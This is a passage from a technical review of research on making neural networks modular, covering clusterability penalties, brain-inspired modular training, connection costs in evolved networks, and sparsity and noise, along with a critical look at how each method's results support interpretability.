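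An appendix to the same paper instead counts the groups that fail when left on alone. A count of 1 then means that each of the other three groups could make the prediction by itself. The modular model had more samples with a count of 1 than the ordinary model. No single group was enough on about 30 per cent of samples in the ordinary model, compared with about 1 per cent in the modular one. These results point to duplication, because three groups that can each produce the same answer are more like the two cat detectors from the start of this report than like specialists.

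The groups might also have contributed little to these predictions. GPT-2 can pass information through its attention heads and residual stream even when most of its ordinary neurons are off. If the modular model still gave the right answers with all four groups off, leaving only one on would show nothing about that group. Switching off one group at a time gave a smaller difference between the models, about 10 percentage points.

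### Why the researchers changed their conclusion

In the abstracts from 2024 and February 2025, Golechha and colleagues claim that regularised networks learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". In the July abstract, they keep only the claim about size. They write that the regularised networks "do not exhibit more task specialization" and no longer describe them as easier to interpret. The new title, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, is neutral.

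The loss did not change between February and July, and the earlier tasks remain. The new Gemma experiments alone could not explain the reversal, because it also covers the image classifiers. The important word seems to be "more", which implies a comparison, and the February charts of accuracy by class showed only regularised networks. Some groups of neurons in an ordinary network will also matter more for trucks than for deer, so these charts can't show that the penalty caused the specialisation. The GPT-2 experiment included an ordinary model, but its results fit duplication at least as well. The reversal therefore looks more like a correct reading of the evidence than a failure to reproduce it.

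The set-up also does little to make the groups specialise. In the CIFAR-10 network, the grouped layer shown in the paper sits between two ungrouped ones. The layer before it can send information about the whole photograph to every group, and the layer after it can take input from all of them. When Béna and Goodman gave two modules the same inputs, the modules specialised only once each was too small to do the whole task. The clusterability loss penalises weights between groups but puts no comparable pressure on what the groups compute.

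### Smaller circuits

The July version keeps the claim about smaller circuits. To measure a circuit, the researchers repeatedly removed connections that contributed nothing to recognising a class. They defined the effective circuit size as the fraction of the network's weights that remained. Because this method takes a lot of computation, the 2024 and February 2025 papers use it only on the image classifiers.

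On CIFAR-10, circuits in the unregularised network were on average 61.25 per cent larger than in the regularised one, with a range of 33.3 to 90 per cent across the ten classes. Measured against the unregularised network, the regularised circuits were about 37 per cent smaller. On MNIST, the unregularised circuits were on average 37.5 per cent larger, with a range of 8.3 to 67.7 per cent. The CIFAR-10 average is probably less precise than it looks. All ten percentages match simple fractions with denominators of ten or less (85.7 per cent is 6/7, for example), so the researchers may have calculated them from rounded circuit sizes.

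The smaller circuits could follow almost automatically from the penalty alone. The CIFAR-10 network has about 267,000 weights, and its circuits contain at most about 1 per cent of them, or 2,700. The grouped layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, of which only 1,024 lie inside groups. The penalty pushes the other 3,072 toward zero, so removing them changes very little.

The circuits are still smaller, so a person would have fewer connections to follow. But the benefit might come from having fewer large weights rather than from arranging them in groups. To test this, researchers could train another network in which the penalty exempts 1,024 randomly placed weights in the same layer. If its circuits shrank by as much, the grouping would not explain the reduction. Researchers would also need to check that each circuit can reject other classes, since a circuit that always outputs "ship" could be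 very small.

Even taken at face value, a 37 per cent reduction is modest next to the effort that worried Shah. If the effort of understanding a network were proportional to circuit size, the reduction would lower his ratio of 50,000 to 1 only to about 31,000 to 1.

### Do separate groups mean fewer linear regions?

The February paper also argues mathematically that modular layers are simpler. One argument concerns networks whose neurons replace negative totals with zero, so that each neuron is either on or off for a given input. As long as no neuron changes state, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The possible inputs therefore divide into regions, each with its own linear function. A layer of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, which limits how many regions it can create.

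Splitting a layer into groups does not lower this limit. Any pattern in one group can in principle occur with any pattern in another, so the numbers of patterns in the groups multiply. For 64 neurons in four groups, the layer's own contribution to the limit is (2¹⁶)⁴ = 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion, the same as without groups. Golechha and colleagues claim that the limit falls because they add the numbers instead, which would give 4 × 2¹⁶, about 262,000.

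Adding the groups' limits is a mistake because the total can be lower than the actual number of regions. Suppose a layer has two inputs, x and y. One group has two neurons that depend only on x, one switching on when x passes 0 and the other when x passes 1. The other group does the same with y. Each group divides its input into three intervals, so together they create 3 × 3 = 9 regions, but adding the limits would allow at most 2² + 2² = 8.

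Separate groups restrict the layer somewhat. If a neuron receives both inputs, its boundary can be a line at any angle, and four such lines can divide a plane into up to 11 regions. Grouping the neurons lowers that maximum to 9.

Even a valid limit would be of little use for describing trained networks. Two layers of 64 neurons allow up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸, but the 60,000 training images in MNIST can fall into at most 60,000 regions. The number of regions that matter depends on the weights the network learns. Researchers could compare networks trained with and without the penalty by gradually changing one image into another and counting the regions it passes through. A lower count with the penalty would show that the function had become simpler near real images, though not that a person could understand it.

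### Do separate groups leave less room for features?

The other argument concerns superposition, in which features interfere only slightly if their directions are nearly perpendicular. The February paper uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to estimate how many directions are available. The lemma states that m points can be projected into n dimensions, with all distances preserved to within a fraction ε, if n is greater than 8 ln(m)/ε². Applied to m perpendicular directions, it guarantees room for roughly

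m = e^(ε²n/8)

nearly perpendicular directions in a layer of n neurons. Golechha and colleagues conclude that dividing a layer into groups replaces one exponential number with a sum of much smaller ones. With ε = 0.5, the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream have room for at least 26 billion directions, whereas four groups of 192 have room for about 1,600 in total. They expect this to make features much easier to find with sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that look for features in a layer's activations.

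The lemma gives only a lower bound on the number of directions that fit, so a smaller bound does not mean that fewer fit. The bound is also nearly useless for small layers. With 64 neurons and ε = 0.5, it guarantees only seven directions, although 64 exactly perpendicular ones fit. The paper's simplified formula omits the factor ε²/8 and would give about 6 × 10²⁷ instead of seven.

The more basic problem is that the smaller total counts only features that stay inside one group, and separating the weights does not force features to do so. If each neuron in a layer receives a weight of 1 from the matching neuron in the previous layer and 0 from all others, C is 1 for any grouping that keeps matching neurons together. Yet each neuron's weighted sum, before the activation function, is an exact copy of the matching neuron's activation. Arranging the weights in blocks therefore does not shrink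 the space of possible activations, and every direction available in one layer is still available in the next.

They do limit how much of that space each neuron can read. In the earlier example of five features in two neurons, suppose the two neurons belong to different groups. A later neuron that reads only neuron 1 receives −0.81 for both feature 3 and feature 4, and 0.31 for both feature 2 and feature 5, so it cannot distinguish the features in either pair. If the task requires such a distinction, training may favour features that stay within one group. Whether this happens would depend on what later neurons need to compute, so it cannot be predicted from a general count of directions. Researchers could look for it by training sparse autoencoders on regularised and ordinary networks and comparing how many features spread across groups.

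## Charging connections for their length

The clusterability loss requires neurons to be grouped before training, and an arbitrary grouping can separate neurons that ought to work together. An alternative is to give every neuron a position in space and penalise each connection by its strength multiplied by its length. A strong connection then incurs a small penalty only if it is short. Neurons that work together should end up side by side, so groups can form without anyone specifying them in advance.

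The idea of penalising long connections comes from neuroscience. A long nerve fibre takes up room, uses energy and delays signals, and some neuroscientists have long suspected that the pressure to keep fibres short also makes brains modular.

### Early experiments with short connections

Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, simulated networks that favoured short connections. These networks tended to split tasks into subtasks, and each unit came to interact mainly with a small neighbourhood of other units. When trained to report both what an object was and where it was, the networks developed a separate module for each answer.

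In *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000) objected that Jacobs and Jordan had themselves fixed the units' positions in an arrangement that made separate modules likely. Later simulations support the objection. In *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria describes networks that he and a colleague grew from simulated cells. Modules appeared only after the researchers had both limited connection length and placed the outputs for the two tasks far enough apart. He warns that it is hard to tell whether such a structure is a good solution or only the best one the imposed layout allows.

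Penalising length may not be necessary for modularity. In *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria evolved networks for a version of the same task, with nine shapes in nine positions on a 5 × 5 grid. The neurons had no positions, and he limited only the share of possible connections a network could have. With no limit, all the hidden neurons served both answers. As he lowered the limit to one half, the number of shared neurons dropped almost to zero.

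Without a limit on connections, whether networks become modular could also depend on the loss. In Bullinaria (2001), *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, small networks evolved modules when trained with squared error but not with cross-entropy, and the cross-entropy networks learned better. Ordinary classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, so they may gain little from becoming modular unless connections are scarce.

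### Evolving networks that pay for connections

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) directly tested whether penalising connections produces modules. The networks received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and the task was to determine whether both sides contained a target pattern. The natural solution is to check each side separately and then combine the results.

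The researchers trained the networks by simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. Each run started with 1,000 random networks, copied the better ones with random changes, and repeated this for 25,000 generations. In 50 runs, selection depended only on accuracy. In another 50, it also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, but this criterion applied only a quarter of the time so that accuracy stayed more important. The inputs and the output had fixed positions, and the program placed the remaining nodes to make the connections as short as possible.

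| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Left and right inputs in different groups | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| One node giving the correct answer for each side | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |

Clune and colleagues call the third row functional modularity, but it depends only on the wiring. An algorithm splits the network into two groups, choosing the split with the highest Q, and the researchers check which inputs fall into each group. The fourth row is better evidence of separate jobs, because it requires two nodes whose outputs perfectly match the answers to the left and right questions. The two percentages imply that in at least 17 per cent of the runs with a cost, the wiring split without producing such a pair.

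The modular networks also adapted faster. When the researchers changed the task for networks that had mastered it, requiring a pattern on either side instead of both, those with a connection cost typically needed 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) later found that a connection cost makes evolved networks hierarchical as well as modular.

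Clune and colleagues found that the length penalty also raised Q, though by less, on a task with no natural parts, in which the network had to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on. A connection penalty can therefore produce structural modules that match no division in the task. They got similar results when they penalised the number of connections instead of their length, or when they randomised the positions of the inputs. As in Bullinaria's simulations, limiting the number of connections seems to have mattered more than keeping them short, at least in networks this small.

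### The loss in brain-inspired modular training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, turned the connection cost into a regulariser for gradient descent. They call the method brain-inspired modular training, or BIMT. It first gives every neuron coordinates. The layers lie one above another, a distance y apart, and the neurons in each layer are evenly spaced along a line of length A. A connection's length is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus y. The loss is then

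total loss = task loss + λ × (sum over connections of length × |weight| + y × sum over neurons of |bias|)

If A is 0, all connections have the same length and the penalty is plain L1. Otherwise, it is L1 with each connection weighted by its length. In some experiments, A was 2 and y was 0.1. A connection running straight up was then penalised 0.1 per unit of weight, while one crossing the full width of the network was penalised about 2.1, or 21 times as much.

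Tam and Dunson's penalty also had a separate strength for each connection, but that strength was based on a weak boundary already in the network, whereas here it depends on a layout that the researcher chooses.

The rescaling trick that lowers the n-cut and raises C is much less useful against this penalty. Suppose a neuron has one incoming and one outgoing connection, each with a weight of 1 and a length of 1, for a total penalty of 2. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 raises the penalty to 10.1, and no rescaling factor brings it below 2.

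### Why neurons have to change places

Gradient descent can change a neuron's weights but cannot move the neuron. A small network shows why this is a problem. It has three rows (inputs, hidden neurons and outputs), each with one neuron on the left and one on the right. Vertical connections have a length of 1 and diagonal ones a length of 3. The network must copy each input to the output on the same side.

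Suppose training sends the left input's signal to the right hidden neuron and the right input's signal to the left one. The network does its task perfectly, but all four of its connections are diagonal. If each has a weight of 1, the length charge is 12. Swapping the positions of the hidden neurons while keeping their connections would make all four vertical and reduce the charge to 4.

The table shows what happens if the weights instead move gradually from the first arrangement to the second.

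| | Length charge | Outputs for inputs 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 1 and 0 |
| Halfway | 8 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| After | 4 | 1 and 0 |

Halfway, all eight possible connections have a weight of 0.5. Both hidden neurons compute the average of the two inputs, so the network cannot distinguish them. The length penalty falls throughout, but the task loss rises before it falls again. Even the first step raises the task loss, because a new vertical connection into a hidden neuron sends the wrong signal to the output that the neuron already feeds. With a moderate λ, gradient descent will therefore shrink the existing weights a little without replacing any connections with shorter ones.

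BIMT therefore combines gradient descent with swaps of neurons' positions. Every 200 steps, it ranks the neurons in each layer by the total absolute weight of their connections and selects the top k. For each of these, it considers a swap with every other neuron in the layer and makes the swap that reduces the length penalty most, if any swap reduces it. Both neurons keep their connections, so the network still computes the same function.

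### What the trained networks looked like

Liu, Gan and Tegmark mostly chose small tasks with a known structure. One network had to compute two formulas with no inputs in common, and it split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. Another had to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². Only three neurons stayed active in one of its hidden layers, and they corresponded to the three squares. A third network calculated the distance between two points, which is the square root of a sum. In one layer, only one neuron stayed active, and its activation closely followed that sum.

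The researchers describe the cost in performance as "no or modest". Their figures include the following.

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Sums of squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance formula | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Addition modulo 59 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

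The errors are small in absolute terms, but the loss on the distance formula rose almost elevenfold, and the network made a third more mistakes on MNIST. On another formula task, however, BIMT reached a lower loss than plain L1 and produced two visible modules, which L1 did not.

In the addition network, three parallel modules fed the output. Two represented the numbers as points on a circle, and the third used a shape like a bow tie. The researchers also switched off the modules one at a time, which cut accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the module.

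The large drops suggest that each part narrows down the possible answers and that the network needs all three to determine a single number. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare the three parts to majority voting, but if each part usually produced the right answer, the other two should have been enough without it. All three parts work on the same sum, so the visible division does not separate different tasks.

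The layout also varied between runs. Random changes to the starting weights with a standard deviation of one millionth altered many of the later connections, and different random seeds produced different numbers of modules. The researchers point out that the results were all tree-like and could be interpreted in a similar way. Even so, someone who had worked out how one trained network functions would have to redo part of the work for the next.

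### Is a tidy drawing easier to understand?

For the smallest networks, the answer seems to be yes. Liu, Gan and Tegmark could read formulas directly off the remaining weights. One network, for example, had learned to approximate a square with a straight line and a single neuron:

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84 σ(1.53x)

Here σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the neuron's activation function. The formula gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1, while the correct value at both points is 1. This is a rough approximation, but a person can check every step of it on paper, as Filan wanted. It is less clear that modularity makes this possible, because a network with only a few working neurons is easy to read wherever those neurons are.

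The drawings can also make a network look more modular than it is. In the copying example, the network already consists of two disconnected halves before the swap. The swap uncrosses the lines in the drawing but leaves the n-cut at 0, because n-cut depends on which neurons connect, not on where they are. Swapping can still help indirectly, since later training with the length penalty can remove long connections that the network no longer needs. But part of the visible improvement comes only from rearranging the neurons, which could also be done to an ordinary network after training.

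Another difficulty is that each line's thickness depends on the weight's size relative to the largest weight in its layer. Liu, Gan and Tegmark acknowledge that their networks look sparse partly because very thin lines are invisible. Many small weights can still matter together, as they did for the clusterability score.

A correct count of the visible neurons can still lead to the wrong explanation. One network learned to combine rearrangements of four objects, and only nine neurons in its first layer stayed active. A 3 × 3 table of numbers can represent each rearrangement, and the researchers describe the match between nine neurons and nine numbers as exact agreement with the theory. But in an appendix, they tested whether the activations were a linear transformation of the numbers in the table, and the best fit left 56 per cent of the activations' total squared size unexplained. They suspect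 that the network combines several representations in a way they have not identified.

A study with human participants could separate these effects. One group would see a BIMT network as trained, and another would see the same network with its neurons in random positions. A third would see an L1 network with the same number of connections, with its neurons rearranged to shorten those connections. If the first and third groups predicted the networks' behaviour equally well, the length penalty would have added little beyond sparsity and a good layout.

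### Modules in a recurrent network

In a recurrent network, the neurons in a layer feed back into one another, so a length penalty can apply within the layer as well as between layers. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, placed 400 such neurons on a 20 × 20 grid and trained them on 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with animals. The tasks shared steps, so a group of neurons could specialise in one step and serve several tasks. They used an ordinary L1 penalty plus an extra penalty for the length of connections within the grid.

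Only about 100 neurons remained important after training, most of them near the middle. The researchers grouped these by how much each neuron's activity varied during each task, ignoring its position and connections. They then counted how many neurons had no neighbour from their own group and measured how widely each group was spread over the grid. For comparison, they shuffled the important neurons' positions 10,000 times. Neurons with similar activity were much closer together than in the shuffles in the BIMT network, but not in networks trained with L1 or no penalty.

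This shows that a neuron's position can be related to its activity, which the experiments on image classifiers in earlier sections did not test. But the comparison with L1 is uneven, because L1 training does not depend on where a neuron sits and so would not make similar neurons neighbours. An L1 network might have equally distinct groups scattered over the grid. Moving its neurons to shorten the connections before running the test would give a fairer comparison. The researchers also did not switch off one group at a time, so each group's effect on the tasks remains unknown.

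BIMT's advantage over L1 depended on how the neurons were arranged. On the grid, BIMT gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. When Liu, Khona and colleagues arranged the neurons in a single line, similar neurons still clustered, but the trade-off was only about as good as with L1. They found the same pattern on a harder set of 84 tasks, also with the neurons in a line.

Neither arrangement guarantees clear boundaries between modules. The length penalty favours short connections, but a network can have only short connections and still lack natural parts. For example, if every neuron in a line connects only to its nearest neighbours, an investigator could cut the line almost anywhere with the same effect. On the grid, some fairly strong long-distance connections also survived, which the researchers think probably link modules. These links would be the first thing to check before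 studying a module on its own.

### Swapping neurons in a transformer

All the experiments in *Seeing is Believing* ran on an ordinary laptop processor in two hours or less. Liu, Gan and Tegmark ask whether BIMT could make large language models easier to interpret but leave the question open. They say the computation needed for swapping is proportional to nkL, where n is the number of neurons in a layer, k the number that BIMT tries to move and L the number of layers.

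The computation needed to swap neurons need not rule out larger models. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 ordinary neurons, so trying to move 30 neurons per layer means comparing about 1.1 million swaps. Each swap affects the lengths of about 3,000 connections, so the comparison involves adding up about 3.4 billion lengths. Training GPT-2 on a few sentences takes a similar amount of arithmetic, and BIMT swaps neurons only once every 200 steps. However, 30 neurons are only 1 per cent of a layer, and trying to move more would increase the computation in proportion.

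The transformer's design is a greater obstacle. Because all the layers share the residual stream, moving one of its dimensions moves it in every layer. A position that shortens connections in one layer may lengthen them in another. Within the attention layers, neurons can swap places only with others in the same head, although whole heads can also swap. Liu, Gan and Tegmark also had to remove layer normalisation, which rescales activations and works against sparsity. Removing it caused no trouble in their two-layer transformer, which had a 32-dimensional stream and learned to infer a line's slope from one example. The model's loss rose from 0.000072 to 0.00018 with BIMT. Deep language models rely on normalisation for stable training, so removing it would be a much larger change for them.

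### Topographic language models

Recent research on language models has used space differently, by encouraging nearby units to represent similar things rather than by penalising long connections. Neighbouring cells in the brain often represent similar things too, and researchers call such an arrangement topographic.

In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) added a topographic loss to several image models and two language models, NanoGPT and GPT-Neo-125M. The larger language model has about 125 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. They report that the loss did not significantly reduce performance and that the models' activations varied along fewer independent directions.

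Fewer directions might make a model simpler to describe, but they could also mean that neighbouring units have become partial copies of one another, as Lange and colleagues suspected happens with dropout. Deb and colleagues also show that their models help predict activity in the brain's visual and language areas. That is useful to neuroscientists but does not establish that a person can follow the models' computations.

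*Topoformer* (2025) obtains a similar arrangement by changing operations inside the transformer. Its developers compared the resulting maps with linguistic distinctions that other researchers proposed, and found that two-dimensional pictures helped them see what different regions responded to. They also found some alignment between the map in their version of the language model BERT and activity patterns in the human language network. But they write that the main dimensions of both maps "were not easily interpreted", and that interpretability is far from solved.

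## Sparsity, noise and changing tasks as sources of modularity

The clusterability loss needs groups chosen in advance, and brain-inspired modular training needs a position for every neuron. Researchers have also applied pressures that need neither, by changing a network's task during training, making its connections sparse, or adding noise to its neurons. Any modules that form this way can't just follow a boundary set beforehand, but modules aren't guaranteed to form.

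### Switching between related goals

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved simulated networks and changed the goal every 20 generations. Successive goals combined the same subproblems in different ways. For example, one goal might be to detect a pattern on both sides of an image, and the next to detect it on either side. Modular networks evolved under these changing goals. A network with a separate detector for each side has to change only the part that combines the two answers, while a network that mixes the two sides from the start may have to change much more.

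Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated switching leads the population to a region where good solutions to each goal are close together, and that the networks in this region seem to be modular. A neuron with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. The first goal is to output 1 when both inputs are 1, which requires a + b = 1. The second is to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and −1, which requires a − b = 1. If both weights start at 0 and always move to the nearest solution of the current goal, they go first to (0.5, 0.5) and then, after one switch, to (1, 0). The second input is now disconnected, and further switches change nothing.

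Training on both examples together would lead to the same weights, so switching is unnecessary here. Goals such as "both sides" and "either side", however, sometimes require opposite answers to the same image. No fixed network can satisfy both, so networks that are easy to change have an advantage. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later analysed a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model suggests a mechanism by which switching between related goals can greatly speed up evolution, as also seen in the simulations.

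Switching between targets does not always increase modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) evolved model gene networks with alternating targets and found no increase in modularity at any setting, or when only half of the genes took part in the changing target. An earlier study had produced modules in gene networks by using two partly overlapping targets, but it presented both at once and represented genes and random disturbances differently.

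The way mutations change connection strengths also seems to matter. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that mutations that add random numbers to the strengths rarely lead to modules. Mutations that multiply the strengths by random numbers do, provided that particular inputs affect particular outputs. Friedlander and colleagues explain that multiplication barely changes a connection that is already close to zero. A factor of 1.5 changes a strength of 1 by 0.5, but a strength of 0.01 by only 0.005, so weak connections tend to stay weak. Gradient descent adds its updates to the weights, so ordinary training may lack this effect unless something like L1 regularisation substitutes for it.

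Sparsity and noise may also amplify other causes of modularity. In the simulations of *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018), gene networks became more modular when they had to produce a second activity pattern as well as the first. The increase was larger when the networks were sparser and when random disturbances to their starting states were more frequent.

### From regularisation to generalisation

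A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization*, combined several of these findings into one argument. It lists dropout, pruning, L1, L2, goal switching and connection costs as causes of modularity, and proposes that dropout, L1 and L2 help networks perform well on new data by making them modular. The author labelled the argument exploratory.

The argument for L1 and L2 is that they penalise connections. The argument for dropout starts with an ant colony, in which specialists do most of the work but other ants can take over when some die. If almost every part of a system is likely to fail, the parts should be interchangeable. If failures are moderately common, the parts should specialise somewhat but also be able to cover for one another. If nothing ever fails, training can add connections between parts wherever they improve performance, until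 the boundaries disappear. On this reasoning, dropout should produce partly redundant modules, because it makes neurons fail at random.

Experiments had supported some of this. Goal switching and connection costs had produced adaptable, modular networks in simulated evolution, and dropout had made image classifiers more modular relative to shuffled versions of the same networks. But Filan and colleagues' results for L1 and L2 were much less consistent than the post implies, and pruning lowered the n-cut mostly by removing connections.

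The causal chain was conjecture, and one of its steps, that redundant systems must be modular, is false in general. Suppose an engineer copies every neuron in a network, including the inputs and outputs, connects each copy to both copies of its neighbours, and halves the weights. The new network has a spare for every neuron, but any grouping that keeps the copies together has the same n-cut as before.

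The last step, from modularity to generalisation, uses "generalisation" in two senses. The evolved networks adapted quickly to a new goal through further generations of evolution, whereas dropout, L1 and L2 are supposed to help a network classify new examples of the same task with no further training. Sparse connections could also improve both modularity and generalisation without either causing the other. Testing whether modularity improves generalisation would require networks that differ in modularity but have the same number and strength of connections.

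A reader asked in the comments whether dropout might be another penalty on connections. The author thought this was possible, but also that dropout might encourage connections, since a neuron might add more in case it lost an important input.

### Five tasks in one network

*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) tested whether L1 makes different tasks use different weights. The network received two numbers, a and b, each written as seven binary digits. It had to output the last seven binary digits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time, using a separate set of seven outputs for each task. It had three hidden layers of 300 neurons each and 194,700 weights in total. The researchers trained 30 networks at each strength of the L1 penalty.

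To find out what each weight did, they set it to zero, measured how much each task's outputs changed, and restored it. They then selected, for each task, the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effects, leaving out any whose effect was negligible. The specialisation score depends on how a weight's effect is divided among the tasks. If pᵣ is the share that falls on task r, then

score = (sum over tasks of pᵣ² − 1/5) ÷ (4/5)

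A weight scores 1 if it affects only one task, 0.375 if it affects two tasks equally, and 0 if it affects all five equally. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with more influential weights counting more.

In the deepest block of weights, between the second and third hidden layers, the median score was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 at strength 1, 0.883 at strength 5 and 0.874 at strength 10. These strengths are five times the λ used in training, so strength 5 means λ = 1. The block before the deepest one became moderately specialised. The first block had a median of 0.278 without a penalty and stayed weakly specialised, with many of its weights serving several tasks.

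These medians come from a faster method that estimates each weight's effect from gradients. Silencing the weights one at a time gave a similar pattern, with specialisation in the two later blocks rising until strength 5 and then levelling off.

At strength 5, L2 produced much less specialisation in the later blocks than L1. With L2, each task also depended on many more weights, and keeping only those weights preserved less of its accuracy. This would be expected if exact zeros matter, since L2 mostly makes weights small without making them zero. But comparing the two at equal strength favours L1, because L2 squares each weight and so penalises small ones much less. For a weight of 0.05, the L1 penalty is 20 times the L2 penalty. A stronger L2 penalty might have narrowed the gap.

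Shi and colleagues suggest that the early layers compute features that several tasks need, while later layers make the tasks easier to separate. A simpler explanation may be that later layers are closer to the outputs. If L1 leaves a neuron in the last hidden layer connected to only one task's outputs, every weight into that neuron can affect only that task. A weight near the input can still affect all five tasks through other neurons.

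### How the selection affects the score

The score counts a weight's effect on a task only if the weight is among those selected for that task. A weight that narrowly makes the cutoff for addition and narrowly misses it for the other four tasks therefore scores 1, although it affects all five almost equally.

The score rises when tasks select fewer weights, even if they select them at random. If each task randomly selected a quarter of the weights, and all selected effects were equal, the score would be about 0.51. If each selected only 5 per cent, it would be about 0.88, because the selections would rarely overlap. L1 removes most of the weights, so each task selects far fewer. In the most compact case from a later experiment, the set for a(a + b) contained only 1.1 per cent of the network's weights. Some of the rise from 0.277 to 0.883 could therefore come from each task needing fewer weights,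 without tasks becoming more likely to avoid one another's weights.

The 5 per cent figure is not a proper baseline, because L1 removes many of the same weights for every task. The five tasks could overlap heavily just because they all rely on the same few surviving weights. A better test would shuffle each task's effects among the surviving weights and recalculate the score, much as Filan and colleagues shuffled weights to test the n-cut.

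In a separate check, Shi and colleagues kept only the weights selected for one task, set the others to zero, and measured accuracy on all five tasks. At strength 5, the network stayed nearly as accurate as before on the chosen task and did worse on the others. They saw similar selectivity with logical operations, with images of digits as inputs, and in a small transformer.

In one experiment, the researchers weighted one task five times as heavily in the loss. When the favoured task was ab or a(a + b), a task kept about 16 to 19 percentage points more of its original accuracy than the other tasks did on average. The gap was much smaller when the favoured task was a² or b². Accuracy here is the share of binary digits that are correct, so it stays fairly high even when the network has lost a task. For instance, the second-to-last binary digit of a square is always 0. The gaps somewhat understate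 the separation, but it is still far from complete.

Favouring ab or a(a + b) improved accuracy on all five tasks. Favouring a² or b² improved accuracy on that task but reduced it on the other four, and favouring a + b reduced accuracy on all five, including addition itself. Favouring a task therefore did not simply give it a larger module at the others' expense.

The researchers also reassembled a(a + b). They used the weights for addition to calculate a + b, then passed the result and a to the weights for multiplication. At strengths 5 and 10, this was at least as accurate as the full network's answer. But the full network could also be run twice, once to add and once to multiply. The test shows that the selected weights still work when connected in a new order, but not that the original network was built from those parts. Reassembly also worked without L1, although the parts were much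 larger.

None of these tests measures whether a task's weights form groups of strongly connected neurons. L1 may therefore separate functions among individual weights while leaving the neurons entangled. Csordás and colleagues had found a similar separation between two sums in a network trained without a modularity penalty.

Shi and colleagues also describe related work on recurrent networks that learn several tasks. *Task-structured modularity emerges in artificial networks and aligns with brain architecture* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) links the emergence of modules to the demands of the tasks, the network's capacity and how its connections grow. Wu and colleagues also kept the pattern of connections that a network had learned, reset the weights and trained it again. The modular pattern improved learning, particularly when capacity was limited. Resetting the weights makes this a more direct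 test of whether the wiring itself is useful.

### Noise that grows with activity

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Daoyuan Qian, Qiyao Liang and Ila Fiete started from noise instead of sparsity. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each depending on only one of four inputs. During training, they added noise to each neuron's activation h, with variance proportional to |h|^α. Setting α = 0 makes the variance constant, α = 1 imitates the Poisson noise seen in the firing of some real neurons, and α = 2 makes the size of the noise proportional to the size of the activation.

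With constant noise, the network mixed the four inputs. With α = 1 or 2, its connections separated into four clear groups, one for each function. Stronger noise made the groups clearer but eventually reduced accuracy.

The researchers then looked for a penalty that would have the same effect without random noise. If noise changes a neuron's activation by η, and the neuron connects to another with weight w, the second neuron's total changes by wη. The average of the squared change is w² times the variance of the noise. Adding this up over the network gives the weighted-activity penalty:

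penalty = sum over connections of weight² × |activation of the sending neuron|^α

When α = 0, the activation drops out and the penalty is L2. The experiments mostly used α = 2.

Constant noise gives separate channels no advantage, as shown by a network that copies two inputs, x and y, through two hidden neurons. Each input is either 0 or 1. In the separate version, one neuron carries x, the other carries y, and each has one outgoing weight of 1. In the mixed version, one neuron carries (x + y)/√2, the other carries (x − y + 1)/√2, and the output layer recovers x and y using four weights of size 1/√2 and a constant. The squared outgoing weights add up to 2 in both versions, so constant noise causes the same error in each.

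The extra 1 in the second mixed neuron is necessary because x − y can be negative, and the neurons replace negative totals with zero. Adding 1 also makes the neuron more active. With α = 2, the penalty on the outgoing connections is as follows.

| x and y | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 |

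If the neurons could take negative values, the extra 1 would be unnecessary and both columns would be the same. This agrees with the experiments, in which a purely linear network did not become modular with α = 2. Activation functions that flatten out for large inputs also weakened the effect.

Penalising activations alone also produced modules, but left some neurons permanently inactive. The weighted version largely avoids this, because a neuron with weak outgoing connections incurs almost no penalty for being active and can become useful again.

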